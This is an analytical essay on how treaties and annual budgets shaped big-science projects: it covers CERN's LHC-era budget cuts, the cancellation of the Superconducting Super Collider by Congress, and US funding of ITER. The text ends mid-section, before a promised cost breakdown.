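Money was already tight when the Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994. Europhysics News (1995) lists the conditions: a three-year budget freeze, only partial compensation for inflation after that, and a planned reduction in staff from 3,000 to 2,300 within ten years.

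According to Times Higher Education, Germany already had a 10% discount on its contribution until 1998 because of the cost of reunification when it asked for a further 8.3% in August 1996. It called the demand non-negotiable. Many delegates suspected that Germany's real reason was the need to cut public spending before the single European currency. The other members refused to give Germany another special deal and insisted that any cut apply to everyone.

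Germany then threatened to withdraw and rejoin on different terms (*CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now—and Pay for It Later*, Physics Today, 1997). Hans Eschelbacher, a German delegate to the Council, said afterwards that Germany had never wanted to leave, only to change its status. Britain and a few others joined Germany in asking for steep cuts.

The other members could have outvoted Germany and Britain, but Llewellyn Smith, by then CERN's director-general, explained that this would not have produced a stable solution because the two countries together paid more than a third of the budget. The Council reached a consensus on 20 December 1996. CERN (1996) reported that members' contributions would be 7.5% below the December 1994 plan in 1997, 8.5% below it in each of the next three years and 9.3% below it from 2001.

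From 1997 to 2008, these reductions totalled 107% of one year's planned contributions (7.5% + 3 × 8.5% + 8 × 9.3%). On an annual budget of 938 million francs, that is about 1 billion francs, more than a third of the LHC's estimated cost of 2.6 billion.

The Council still kept the LHC's own funding intact and brought its completion forward from 2008 to 2005, helped by money from the United States, Japan and other non-members. CERN could spread the payments until 2008 and borrow from banks to cover the gap. The members also promised to make every effort not to let contributions fall below the new level before 2008. Ken Pounds, a British delegate, said that CERN could now count on members paying each year.

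CERN's staff and its smaller experiments bore most of the cost. Employees took a 2.5% pay cut in return for five and a half extra days of leave and filed nearly 1,400 appeals against the cut, according to Physics Today's *CERN Plans to Reduce Costs through Voluntary Pay Cuts*. CERN also closed two successful experimental facilities to free money for the LHC.

The Dutch delegate Bernard de Wit admitted at the time that the plan had no reserve for surprises. When a large cost overrun appeared in 2001, the Council asked CERN to find the money internally. According to CERN, management planned to move 500 million francs to the LHC from other work, and CERN Courier reported that two older accelerators would stop for the whole of 2005. The LHC first ran in September 2008. Its members had kept the project going, but it moved more slowly and displaced much other work.

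### The cuts of 2010

In June 2010, the Council asked for savings in CERN's plan for 2011 to 2015. This time the pressure came from many governments at once, after the financial crisis. In a memo quoted in Physics World's *CERN faces €250m budget cuts*, director-general Rolf-Dieter Heuer told staff that every member was cutting spending at home and that it was hard to argue for exempting CERN.

The revised plan cut 343 million francs from the programme, about 6.9% of the original request, according to *Major budget cuts to slow world's biggest atom smasher* (2010). Lower contributions accounted for 135 million of this, and most of the rest went towards repairing CERN's pension and health insurance funds. According to CERN's later plan for 2012 to 2016, members would pay 60 million francs a year less from 2012 than in 2010.

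CERN again put the LHC first. CERN (2010) announced that a new linear accelerator would start in 2016 instead of 2015, research on possible successors to the LHC would slow down, and all of CERN's accelerators would stop for 2012. CERN later postponed the shutdown, so the LHC was running in 2012 when physicists there found the Higgs boson.

### Why Germany got its cut and Spain did not

A member's share of the budget largely determines how much it can win by threatening to leave. Suppose a member pays a share *s* of the total and will stay only if everyone's contributions fall by a fraction *c*. CERN loses *s* of its budget if the member leaves and nobody else pays more, and *c* if the Council gives way, so giving way leaves CERN with more money only if *c* is smaller than *s*.

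- Germany in 1996 asked for a cut of about 8.5% and paid roughly a fifth of the budget, so it was cheaper for CERN to agree.
- Britain in 1985 wanted 25% off and paid roughly 15% on later figures, so it was cheaper for CERN to let it go.
- Spain in 1968 paid about 4%, so hardly any general cut would have been worth making to keep it.

Spain had asked for a discount only for itself, though. On this arithmetic, the other members should have agreed, since half of Spain's contribution was better than none. But they had probably learned from the earlier discounts that Spain would ask again, and other members might have followed. The same worry about special treatment appeared openly in 1996.

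The calculation also leaves out that a general cut saves every member money, while a departure saves the remaining members nothing. Finance ministries elsewhere may therefore have been happy for Germany to make the demand.

The US Congress can cut a project's funding on its own, but under the CERN treaty, a member that wants to pay less has to persuade the others to reduce the total budget, change the formula for dividing it or grant an exemption. Each of these takes months to negotiate, which gives the other members time to protect the main machine. Since 1968, every serious complaint has ended in one of those three ways.

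None of this made members pay what they had originally planned. The 1996 agreement and the 2010 plan were lawful under the Convention, and the budget tables listed every member that paid its reduced share as in full standing. A count of exits and arrears would therefore leave out both episodes. Yet a lawful cut of a billion francs leaves a laboratory as short of the money it needs to finish a machine as a billion francs in uncollectable debt would.

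### Who pays at home

In Britain, the CERN subscription has usually been paid by a research council that also pays for physicists' salaries, students and equipment, so any increase in the subscription leaves less money for them. After the 1996 cut, Pounds, who ran the council responsible for particle physics, said the lower subscription would help "very considerably" in funding British physicists at CERN, according to Times Higher Education.

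In 1977, when international subscriptions took 30% of the Science Research Council's spending, an MP asked what the government would do about the unstable pound (Hansard, 1977). Ministers planned to adjust the next year's budget for the exchange rate. By the 1980s, as described above, the council was absorbing exchange-rate changes itself.

The size of the shock depends on which currency moves, because CERN converts national incomes into Swiss francs when it sets the shares. Suppose a member like Britain has a 15% share and the pound loses 10% against every other currency.

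1. The bill in francs stays the same until CERN sets a new scale, so it costs 11% more in pounds.
2. On the new scale, Britain looks poorer in francs, and its share falls from 15% to about 13.7%.
3. The bill in pounds is then only about 1.5% higher than before the fall.

A rise in the Swiss franc against all the other members' currencies is worse. The shares barely change, so there is no correction. Nearly every member pays about 11% more in its own currency for as long as the franc stays high. Annual scales have made the first kind of shock shorter, but it can still leave a research council with a fixed yearly budget short of money for several months.

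#### 2007–08

The British funding crisis of 2007–08 is a less clear example of the problem than one might expect, because currency had little to do with it. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), created in April 2007 from two older councils, reportedly faced an £80 million shortfall. The House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Fourth Report* traced a £75 million gap to the running costs of two British facilities, the Diamond X-ray source and the ISIS neutron source, which the merged budget had never covered.

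However, the government had also just made STFC responsible for exchange-rate risk. The Institute of Physics and Royal Astronomical Society objected that the ministry had previously covered changes in exchange rates and national income from its own reserve. The pound then fell from about 2.4 Swiss francs in 2007 to 1.58, by CERN's figures, in the second half of 2010. That raised a bill of 100 million francs from about £42 million to £63 million, before any change in Britain's share.

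STFC kept paying CERN and looked for savings elsewhere. It pulled out of planning for a future linear collider and tried to reduce its part in the Gemini telescopes in Hawaii and Chile. Gemini's board treated this as notice of withdrawal, which carried a penalty of about £7 million. STFC then decided to stay until at least 2012 and sell half of its observing time.

STFC also stopped supporting research with EISCAT, a group of radars in northern Scandinavia, but kept paying its subscription because it had recently made a five-year commitment. EISCAT's director said that remaining a member without using the radars would badly damage Britain's credibility.

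#### 2026

The same trade-off is back. STFC must find £162 million in savings over four years, according to Physics Today's *UK physical scientists brace for new round of funding cuts*. Its core budget is flat, and UKRI's *STFC details outcomes for future physics projects* blames energy prices, staff costs, a larger programme and unfavourable exchange rates. (UKRI is STFC's parent body.)

STFC has promised to pay all its international subscriptions in full. UKRI forecasts that spending on international facilities, including CERN, will rise by 19%, from £295 million in 2025–26 to £350 million in 2029–30. However, the scheduling of payments made spending in 2025–26 unusually low, and the increase measured from 2024–25 is only about 4%.

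Over the same four years, the budget for particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics will fall by 2.7%, and the budget for the large British facilities will fall by 15%. Philip Burrows, an accelerator physicist at Oxford, told Physics World that the cuts were "like buying a Formula-1 car but not being able to afford the driver". STFC won't fund a planned British-led upgrade of LHCb, one of the LHC's experiments, and expects to give 80% of the planned support to the upgrade of another.

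These cuts aren't defection, since Britain is paying everything it owes. But they reduce what Britain gets from CERN, which gives physicists less reason to defend the subscription next time.

### Other reasons why CERN has lasted

The treaty alone cannot explain why Spain left while its neighbours stayed, because the same rules applied to all of them. It could still have made every member less likely to leave, but so could several other things.

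#### Scientific success

CERN's discoveries gave governments a reason to stay but did not protect its budget. Two CERN scientists shared the Nobel Prize in 1984, and Kendrew's group recommended its 25% cut the following June, in a report that praised CERN at length. CERN's success probably helps to explain why Britain never carried out its threat to leave, though Spain's departure shows that a government with few physicists could ignore that success.

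#### No rival machine

Kendrew's group thought it unrealistic that different regions would ever again build similar large colliders at the same time. After Congress cancelled the SSC in 1993, a country that wanted to work at the highest energies had no alternative to CERN. Germany had its own important accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, but in 1996 it still planned to rejoin CERN.

Leaving CERN did not necessarily mean losing access, however. Physicists from non-member countries had long used its accelerators, and their governments usually helped pay for detectors but not for the accelerators. A member could have tried to leave and get the same terms. CERN made this less attractive in the 1990s, when it asked the largest group of outside users, the Americans, to help pay for the LHC.

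#### Modest cost

Germany's contribution for 2026 is about 250 million francs, or roughly three francs per resident. That is a tiny part of the national budget but a much larger part of the budget of the agency that pays it. In the 1970s, Britain's spending on CERN peaked at a tenth of its science budget. This may be why British threats to leave came so often from scientists and science officials who wanted the money for other research.

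#### Several large payers

CERN's members vary greatly in size. In 2011, Germany, France, Britain and Italy together paid 61% of all member contributions. But no member paid more than a fifth, so CERN could survive the loss of any one of them. The remaining members would each have had to pay 24% more to replace Germany's contribution, 18% more to replace Britain's, and 1.3% more to replace Finland's.

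The last explanation is the most convincing one for CERN's survival as an organization, since it would have held even under a much weaker treaty. It doesn't explain why the members stayed. The lack of a comparable machine elsewhere seems at least as important a reason for that as the Convention, and it would have applied just as strongly to members of an informal club.

### The next collider

CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, the Future Circular Collider (FCC), would test several of these explanations. It would need a new circular tunnel about 91 km long. CERN's feasibility study of March 2025 put the cost of the first stage at about 15 billion francs, or twelve years of total member contributions at the 2026 level. If members split this cost on the usual contribution scale, Germany would owe about 3 billion francs.

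In 2024, Germany's research ministry questioned whether the proposed Future Circular Collider was affordable and said that Germany would not raise its contribution to pay for it. Germany raised this objection before the Council had voted on the project, whereas the pressure in 1996 came after the Council had approved construction of the LHC. A member that objects before the vote does not break a commitment or need to leave CERN.

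In December 2025, CERN announced that private donors, including the Breakthrough Prize Foundation and a fund created by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, had pledged about €860 million toward the Future Circular Collider (FCC). That is a large sum for basic physics, but it would cover only about 5% of the collider's cost. The same month, the group preparing Europe's strategy for particle physics recommended the FCC as CERN's next large machine, with a cheaper version as the fallback.

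The Council expects to decide on construction around 2028. If it approves the collider as a separate programme, a minimum period of participation could bind the members that join. But Germany could stay in CERN without joining, and the other members would then have to cover its share of the cost or build something smaller.

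## The Superconducting Super Collider: a project voted on every year until it was cancelled

The House of Representatives first voted to end the Superconducting Super Collider in June 1992. The Senate saved the project, which lasted another sixteen months. Between 1989 and October 1993, the estimated cost almost doubled, and support in the House fell from 78% of the members voting to 34%.

A treaty could have dealt directly with one cause of the cancellation, the lack of foreign money, if the United States had negotiated it early enough. It would have done much less about the rising cost, the poor management and the pressure to cut the budget deficit.

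### The rising estimate

President Reagan approved the collider in January 1987, when its estimated cost was $4.4 billion. According to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994), the estimate rose to $5.9 billion in 1989 and $8.3 billion in 1991. By 1993 it was at least $11 billion, which the article gives as the main reason most members of Congress wanted to stop the project.

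Part of the apparent rise is inflation. In *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993), Victor Rezendes of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, puts the Department of Energy's 1987 estimate at $5.3 billion with expected inflation included. On that basis, the estimated cost slightly more than doubled in six years.

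According to Riordan, it became clear in late 1989 that the collider needed roughly $2 billion more to be sure of reaching its intended collision rate. Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of Stanford's accelerator laboratory, wanted to save hundreds of millions of dollars by lowering the collision energy by an eighth. An advisory panel unanimously kept the original energy in 1990. Its reasons were partly political, since a weaker machine would have been closer to the one CERN was planning, and opponents were already asking why American physicists didn't join that project instead.

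The increase from $8.25 billion to $11 billion had two main parts. The 1991 estimate had left out about $1.2 billion in costs, including the detectors, which the department expected to fund from other sources. In April 1993, the Clinton administration then proposed to spend less each year and finish three years later, which would add at least $1.6 billion, more than half of the increase.

A slower project costs more because it pays its overheads for longer. Suppose the remaining work costs *W*, the overheads cost *h* a year, and the yearly budget is *B*. The project takes *W*/(*B* − *h*) years and costs *WB*/(*B* − *h*) in total. As an invented example, suppose the work costs $4 billion and the overheads are $200 million a year. With a budget of $600 million a year, the project takes ten years and costs $6 billion. With $400 million a year, it takes twenty years and costs $8 billion.

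The collider's staff found the same pattern in their own plans. They found that if federal funding were held at $650 million a year, construction would take 18 months longer and cost $570 million more. At $550 million a year, they could not finish without changing the plan, because overheads and inflation would absorb most of the money after 2000.

Congress had already caused a smaller delay of this kind. For fiscal 1993, it provided $514.5 million of the $650 million requested, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Outgoing DOE Secretary Urges Full Funding for SSC* (1993). James Watkins, then energy secretary, estimated that the $135.5 million cut would eventually add $50 million to $200 million to the total cost, depending on how soon Congress restored the money.

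### Eight votes

| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | House | 331 | 92 | 78% |
| May 1991 | House | 251 | 165 | 60% |
| July 1991 | Senate | 62 | 37 | 63% |
| June 1992 | House | 181 | 232 | 44% |
| August 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 | 66% |
| June 1993 | House | 150 | 280 | 35% |
| September 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 | 58% |
| October 1993 | House | 143 | 282 | 34% |

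Physics Today's *Making News by Calling It Quits, Bucy Leaves a Message* reports that the size of the opposition startled the collider's supporters in July 1991, when the Senate voted directly on the project for the first time. Dale Bumpers, the Arkansas Democrat who led the Senate opposition, mocked the rise from $4.4 billion to $8.25 billion as an increase of nearly 200%. The actual increase was 88%, but the exaggeration doesn't seem to have hurt his case.

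In June 1992, the House removed $450 million for the collider and left $34 million to shut it down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Super Collider* (1992). Dennis Eckart, the Ohio Democrat behind the amendment, presented it as a test for members who had called for a balanced budget the week before. The Senate voted to keep the project that August (Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 446*). In September the House reversed itself and approved the money, angering the collider's opponents (American Institute of Physics' *House Passes SSC Funding Bill; SSC Opponents Outraged* (1992)).

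The collider lost a vote in the House in 1992, but the Senate could save it because the two chambers have to agree on one bill. When their versions differ, a conference committee of members from both chambers writes a compromise. The members who negotiated the energy budget came from the appropriations committees, where the collider had strong support, and the project survived. So losing one vote does not always end an annually funded project.

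Its supporters tried the same route in 1993. The House voted to end the project on 24 June, and the American Institute of Physics' *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) notes that opponents planned to insist that the conference respect "the will of the House". On 30 September, the Senate again voted for full funding (American Institute of Physics' *Back from the Precipice* (1993)). Critics were kept out of the conference, which restored the full $640 million.

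This time the House rejected the compromise. On 19 October, it voted almost two to one to send the bill back to conference with instructions to terminate the collider. J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, the collider's main supporter in the Senate, said that the House was wrong but had "a right to be wrong" (American Institute of Physics, *Back to the Precipice*, 1993). The conference agreed two days later (American Institute of Physics, *It's Over*, 1993), and the Senate approved the final bill by 89 votes to 11.

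By then the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas $409 million. Contractors had dug about 24 km of the 87 km tunnel.

In fiscal 1994 Congress gave the collider the same $640 million that it would have received for construction, but only to close it down, so cancellation saved nothing from that line of the budget that year. In January 1993 Watkins had predicted that closing would cost $278 million, but by March 1994 the department's estimate was $568 million, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1994). That estimate excluded a claim by Texas for a refund of $539 million.

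### The search for foreign money

In January 1991, the Department of Energy set a goal of $1.7 billion in foreign contributions, about a fifth of the estimated cost. It expected over $1 billion of this from Japan and at most $500 million from all other countries. Western European governments had committed most of their physics money to CERN. GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) reports that little had arrived by the end of September 1992.

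| Country | What the two sides had discussed | Contribution under agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | More than $1 billion | None |
| Russia | Work that would save up to $63 million | $9.3 million |
| China | Work that would save up to $36 million | $4.5 million |
| India | A pledge of $50 million in components | $1.0 million |
| South Korea | Staff time worth $30 million, or magnets worth $40–50 million | None |

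Foreign contributions came to $14.8 million, less than 1% of the goal, and the laboratories had finished only about a quarter of that work. Most of the total was discounts on work the department paid for. China, for example, agreed to build part of an accelerator for $3.2 million. The department had expected that part to cost $7.7 million in the United States, and it counted the difference as China's contribution.

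South Korea offered 240 person-years of work, and its officials said the country would benefit from the training. The department wanted equipment instead, and the talks stalled.

The United States asked Japan for less each time. It first asked for $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Urged to Fully Fund Super Collider*. By December 1991, Watkins was asking for $1.25 billion in equipment and no cash (Los Angeles Times, *Japan to Receive New Collider Pitch*, 1991). In early 1993, officials drafted a letter for President Clinton asking Japan's prime minister for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected strongly, because the letter might suggest that Washington cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia. Riordan, who found the memos in Clinton's presidential library, says Clinton never sent the letter.

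#### Who should commit first?

Japanese officials told GAO that they would contribute only if both the administration and Congress strongly supported the project. But many members of Congress wanted foreign money before they would give that support. In 1990 the House passed a bill that capped federal spending at $5 billion and required foreign governments to pay 20% of the cost.

The two conditions conflicted the following year. W. Henson Moore, the deputy energy secretary, warned that the foreign money might never come unless Congress provided the full $534 million requested for fiscal 1992, according to D Magazine's *Second Thoughts on the Super Collider*. Senator Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming voted for the money but said he would find it much harder to support the project again without firm foreign commitments. Congress provided $50 million less than requested.

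In its 1993 report, the Senate Appropriations Committee accepted that foreign governments were reluctant to make firm commitments because of "the annual debate over continued funding" in Congress. It said the United States should build the collider whether or not they contributed. The American Institute of Physics' *Senate DOE Appropriations Report Language* (1993) reproduces the report.

In January, Watkins had asked Congress to appropriate the remaining $5.5 billion at once, which would have ended the yearly votes without a treaty. But the proposal failed: the amount was ten times the previous year's funding, and Congress had already nearly cancelled the project.

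Either side could have committed first if it had trusted the other to follow. If Japan had been confident that $1 billion would satisfy Congress, it could have offered the money and secured the project. Its reluctance suggests that it doubted this or did not want the collider enough. There is also evidence for the second explanation, since Physics Today reported in 1991 that few Japanese scientists favoured a large contribution while their own university laboratories needed rebuilding.

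The United States had also made partnership unattractive from the start. The Reagan administration presented the collider as a way to restore American leadership in physics, so other countries could join only as junior partners. One proposed site crossed from New York into Canada, which would have supplied cheap electricity. The Department of Energy ruled the site out because the cheap electricity would have given it an unfair advantage over sites within a single state.

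### Why Congress cancelled it

The American Institute of Physics' *Looking Back* (1993), written a week after the decision, listed nine causes for the cancellation, beginning with the cost. Cost alone can't explain the outcome, because other accelerators have survived large overruns. By Riordan's figures, the Large Hadron Collider's cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to over 4.3 billion in 2009.

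Poor management made the cost harder to defend. The main contractor, an association of universities, had no working system for tracking costs and schedules until December 1992, and the early reports were inaccurate. In July 1991, the contractor signed two magnet contracts for $117 million more than the estimate, and it did not start recording the difference until April 1993. Riordan argues that the managers were getting the project under better control by then, but it already had a bad reputation in Congress.

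The budget deficit gave members of Congress a reason to cut the collider to show they were serious about spending. Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate in physics who lobbied for it, told Physics Today that many members needed a "symbolic act of budget cutting". They could cut the collider safely because neither they nor their voters understood it.

First-term representatives were particularly hostile to the collider, and 81 of the 113 who took part in the key House vote of 1993 opposed it. Without any first-term votes, it would still have lost by roughly 200 to 115. Opposition had also grown among experienced members.

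The end of the Cold War is harder to assess as a cause. It weakened the argument that particle physics served national strength. That argument had helped American physicists win money for decades. But the House voted 331 to 92 for construction in 1989, when the Cold War was ending, and support there had dropped by May 1991, before the Soviet Union collapsed. The project's rising cost fits the timing of that drop at least as well.

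Riordan's view that the collider was too large for one country combines several of these causes. He argues that a project of this size needed allies whose aims conflicted with the physicists'. Texan politicians wanted jobs, which let critics attack the collider as a gift to Texas, and engineers from the defence industry clashed with the scientists. I find this more convincing than any single cause on the list, though it is hard to test, since the United States has paid for much larger military projects alone.

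The yearly votes gave the collider's opponents a new chance to stop it every year, but they did not make it badly run, and they added to its cost only through delays. If Congress had provided all the money in 1989, when more than three-quarters of the House was in favour, opponents would have needed a new law to take it back. They would probably have failed to pass one in 1993, because the Senate was still voting to fund the collider that September. However, the 1989 estimate was $5.9 billion, so the project would still have needed more money from Congress long before it was finished.

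### What a treaty would have changed

A treaty lets governments commit at the same time, so none has to go first. This would have helped with the dispute between Congress and Japan, if Japan wanted the collider. After failing to find partners for the collider, the White House promoted a forum on large science projects at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Physics Today reported in 1994 that the forum wanted governments to sign a treaty or another binding agreement that would enforce participation.

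However, foreign money would not have closed the gap by 1993. Congress had limited the federal share to $5.6 billion. Even if foreign governments had paid the full $1.7 billion and Texas its $1 billion, Washington would have had to pay about $8.3 billion of an $11 billion total, almost 50% over the limit. A Japanese contribution might still have changed some votes by showing that another government thought the project worthwhile, but about 70 members would have had to change sides to reverse the October vote.

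A treaty might also have been difficult to approve. The collider fell short of the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in all three Senate votes in the table. It came closest in August 1992, when it was one vote short. Support was probably stronger in the 1980s, and the president could have used an executive agreement instead. Either way, the money would have depended on the House, which ended the project.

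A signed agreement would not have been enough to reassure Japan either. The United States and Japan were already partners in the space station, under an agreement that required each government to do its utmost to provide the money. In 1993 the Clinton administration ordered large cuts to the station without consulting Japan. In the Los Angeles Times article *Japan Unhappy With Space Station Cutback* (1993), two Japanese officials said this had damaged the chances that Japan would help with the collider.

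A treaty signed around 1985 could have done more, because the partners would have helped to choose the machine. They might have insisted on a smaller one and might not have put it in Texas. If Riordan is right that a smaller collider would probably have survived, a treaty would have helped less by binding Congress than by stopping American physicists and politicians from choosing a project that Congress would later want to abandon.

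### The case for yearly control

Congress had good reasons to want the power to stop the project. In 1989 a senior Energy Department official said the department would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all. Four years later the estimate was nearly twice that, more than 80% of the work remained, and GAO could not say how much higher the cost would go. A legislature that votes the money each year can hold a department to such a promise.

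Yearly control also gave Congress information, because the department and its contractor had to answer questions each year to get their money. GAO's audits helped members decide how to vote. Congress could also make the collider's director testify under oath, which, as Riordan points out, nobody could do to the head of CERN. He regards CERN's protection from politicians as a strength, and it is for physicists, though taxpayers may see it differently.

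The money already spent gave Congress little reason to continue. In April 1992, GAO expected funding to become more secure as the investment grew, even if costs rose and foreign governments paid nothing (*Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider*, 1992), but this lock-in did not happen. By October 1993, about $2 billion had been spent, and finishing the collider would cost at least another $9 billion. That was more than the official January 1991 estimate for the whole project, so the spending had not reduced the amount left to pay.

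Being able to cancel a project can make a government more willing to start it. Suppose a machine is worth $8 billion to a country and is equally likely to cost $5 billion or $12 billion. A government that has to finish it can expect to lose $0.5 billion on average, so it should refuse. Now suppose the government learns the true cost after spending $2 billion, and can then cancel by paying $0.6 billion to close the site. It can expect to gain $0.2 billion on average, so it should go ahead. If a treaty made cancellation impossible, a careful legislature might never approve the machine.

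Annual votes protect American taxpayers by letting Congress cancel a project, but they also put foreign partners' contributions at risk. Partners may therefore stay out, as Japan did.

Yearly control did not work especially well in this case. Congress could have stopped the collider in 1990 or 1991, when the cost estimate passed $8 billion and contractors had built very little. Instead it funded the project below the planned level, which raised the total cost, and then cancelled it because it cost too much. Many members also knew little about what they were judging. One told an Energy Department witness that nobody on his subcommittee could challenge him, "because we don't know a damn thing."

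Congress seems to have recognized that the problem went beyond one collider. The law that ended the project also ordered the energy secretary to report on whether the United States should continue with large research projects and how it should pay for them (American Institute of Physics' *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993)).

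## The United States in ITER, before and after the treaty

The United States has taken part in ITER under two agreements. The first covered only the reactor's design, and after it expired in 1998, Congress made the government drop out. The second, signed in 2006, commits the members to build the reactor. Since then the United States has often paid less than it planned. It has been free to give notice of withdrawal since October 2017 but has not left.

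The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because, between the two agreements, the reactor's estimated price roughly halved and the number of partners grew from four to seven.

### 1998: the design agreement runs out

By the summer of 1998, the four partners had given up on the reactor they had designed, which would have cost at least $8 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics' *News on ITER, Brookhaven National Laboratory* (1998). They agreed to postpone any decision to build for three years while they looked for something cheaper. The Department of Energy wanted to extend the design agreement for that purpose. Its fusion advisers and the president's science advisers had both encouraged it to stay in ITER or a more modest alternative.

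The Senate Appropriations Committee wanted a wider review of fusion technologies before the department made any new commitments. The House Appropriations Committee objected to the extension outright. It offered no money for ITER, the cheaper version known as "ITER-Lite" or the joint design team, and said the department could use money left from earlier years to close down its part. It also doubted that the tokamak, the doughnut-shaped magnetic device on which ITER is based, was the most promising technology.

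Committee reports of this kind do not have the force of law, but a department that ignores one has to ask the same committee for money the following year. James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House Science Committee, came close to saying this in a letter of 25 June, when he warned the department that signing could have "adverse consequences" for fusion research and other science programmes.

Federico Peña, then energy secretary, had argued in a letter six days earlier that staying in ITER was the cheapest route to a large fusion experiment. He asked Joseph McDade, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the funding, to agree to the extension. The ITER Council, meeting in Tokyo, urged the parties that had not signed the extension to do so quickly. The agreement expired on 21 July, and the United States had still not signed the extension.

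Two months later, Bill Richardson, the new energy secretary, talked to McDade and then signed a one-year extension backdated to 22 July, the American Institute of Physics reported that week. Sensenbrenner accused the department of going back on a letter saying it did not intend to sign without Congress's agreement. He said the partners had spent more than ten years and $1 billion on a device that nobody could afford. Congress provided no money for ITER, and American participation stopped in October.

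The United States refused to renew its agreement but did not breach it, so the episode shows only what can happen when a state has not committed to build and its legislature dislikes the likely cost.

### Why Washington came back

The European Union, Japan and Russia carried on, as they had said they would, and in 2001 finished designing a smaller reactor. It would produce about 500 megawatts of fusion power instead of 1,500, for about half the original price.

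In January 2003, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would join the negotiations to build ITER. One reason was the lower price. Another was that American fusion scientists had largely agreed in 2002 that they needed an experiment with a burning plasma, a gas that its own fusion reactions keep hot, and that ITER was the best way to get one. They kept FIRE, the national design, as a fallback. The United States could rejoin ITER only because the other three partners had continued after it stopped in 1998.

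The United States lost very little by leaving ITER. It missed about four years of joint work and rejoined a cheaper project, paying the same share of the construction cost as every other member except the host. The exit probably did not cause the lower price, since the four partners were already looking for a cheaper design before the agreement expired. But a government that remembered the episode would have little reason to fear leaving again.

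Congress set conditions this time. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 allowed the energy secretary to negotiate an agreement, provided that it clearly defined what the United States would pay. The Congressional Research Service lists the other requirements, which included the following:

- American manufacturers had to make a share of the high-technology components at least as large as the American share of the cost.
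- The United States would not pay for overruns on components that other members made.
- American researchers had to have full access to the data and a fair share of the experiments.

Under the first condition, most of the money would stay in the United States. The second protected the budget from other members' mistakes, but not from American ones.

The United States joined ITER through what the Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* calls a "Congressional-Executive Hybrid Agreement," rather than a treaty in the constitutional sense. The document notes that the other six members joined by treaty. The ITER Agreement is equally binding on the United States, and the House had already voted to let the negotiations go ahead.

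### What the United States has paid since

The figures below for 2007 to 2024 come from the Congressional Research Service, and the last three come from the Department of Energy. Figures up to 2023 are in 2023 dollars, and later ones are in each year's dollars.

| Fiscal year | ITER budget ($ million) | Share of US fusion budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 90 | 19% |
| 2008 | 37 | 9% |
| 2009 | 180 | 32% |
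| 2010 | 189 | 32% |
| 2011 | 109 | 22% |
| 2012 | 140 | 27% |
| 2013 | 162 | 33% |
| 2014 | 255 | 40% |
| 2015 | 192 | 32% |
| 2016 | 147 | 26% |
| 2017 | 62 | 13% |
| 2018 | 146 | 23% |
| 2019 | 156 | 23% |
| 2020 | 280 | 36% |
| 2021 | 265 | 36% |
| 2022 | 248 | 34% |
| 2023 | 242 | 32% |
| 2024 | 240 | 30% |
| 2025 | 200 | 25% |
| 2026 | 171 | 21% |
| 2027 (requested) | 78 | 10% |

The annual US budget for ITER has varied widely. It was more than seven times as large in 2020 as in 2008, and it fell by more than half between 2016 and 2017.

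Accounts of the 2008 cut give different figures for what was left. The planned $160 million was in the dollars of the time, but the $37 million in the table is in 2023 dollars, equal to about $26 million in January 2008 at the Congressional Research Service's conversion rate. Some accounts give about $10.7 million because they count only what the law of December 2007 left, not the roughly $15 million that a supplementary law added the following summer. On either figure, Congress cut the planned payment by more than 80% in the first budget it passed after the Agreement entered into force.

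The 2017 low, about $50 million in that year's dollars, resulted from an attempt in the Senate to end U.S. payments. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed no money for ITER in its bills for fiscal 2016, 2017 and 2018, but the House wanted to continue, and each year's final law included some money. In the first two of those years, no member could yet give notice of withdrawal, so if the Senate committee had won in either, the United States would have remained a member while paying nothing that year.

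US funding recovered just as withdrawal became legal. It more than doubled in 2018 and almost doubled again in 2020. Congress added $256 million through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which the table leaves out. If the ban on withdrawal had been the only thing keeping the United States in, funding would have been expected to fall once the ban ended. It more likely rose because ITER was better run by then. The Department of Energy blames some of the earlier trouble on poor management and leadership at the ITER Organization, and says the project got a proper schedule and budget shortly after a new director-general arrived in March 2015.

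### The reassessment of 2026

In 1998 the Department of Energy wanted to stay in ITER, but Congress refused to pay. More recently, the department itself has tried to cut funding. It asked for $77.5 million for 2026, and Congress provided more than twice that amount. The department asked for $77.5 million again for 2027.

Its stated reason is a "reassessment of how ITER fits in the overall U.S. fusion strategy", which includes a review of partnerships and of fusion investments that might bring results quickly. The reassessment draws on an independent study of ITER's latest schedule and cost, which an American-led team from several member countries presented to the ITER Organization in autumn 2024. The department has not announced that it intends to leave. The same budget document describes the United States as a co-owner of ITER and still includes plans for it to pay its full $6.5 billion.

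Congress had not settled the final sum for 2027 when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026. The president had sent his request on 3 April (Congressional Research Service, *Energy and Water Development*), and the House Appropriations Committee had approved the House version by 34 votes to 25 in May (*Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act*, 2026). That bill gives the Office of Science, which pays for ITER, $8.53 billion, compared with the $7.14 billion requested (House Science Committee, *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). The bill therefore rejects at least some of the administration's cuts to science, but the total does not show how much ITER would receive. Chuck Fleischmann, who chairs the House subcommittee on energy spending, said in October that he expected the bill to pass before 11 December (Defense Daily,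 *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*).

The split between hardware and cash is more informative than the total. The Department of Energy breaks down the $6.5 billion as follows, in millions of dollars. The hardware column includes design and research.

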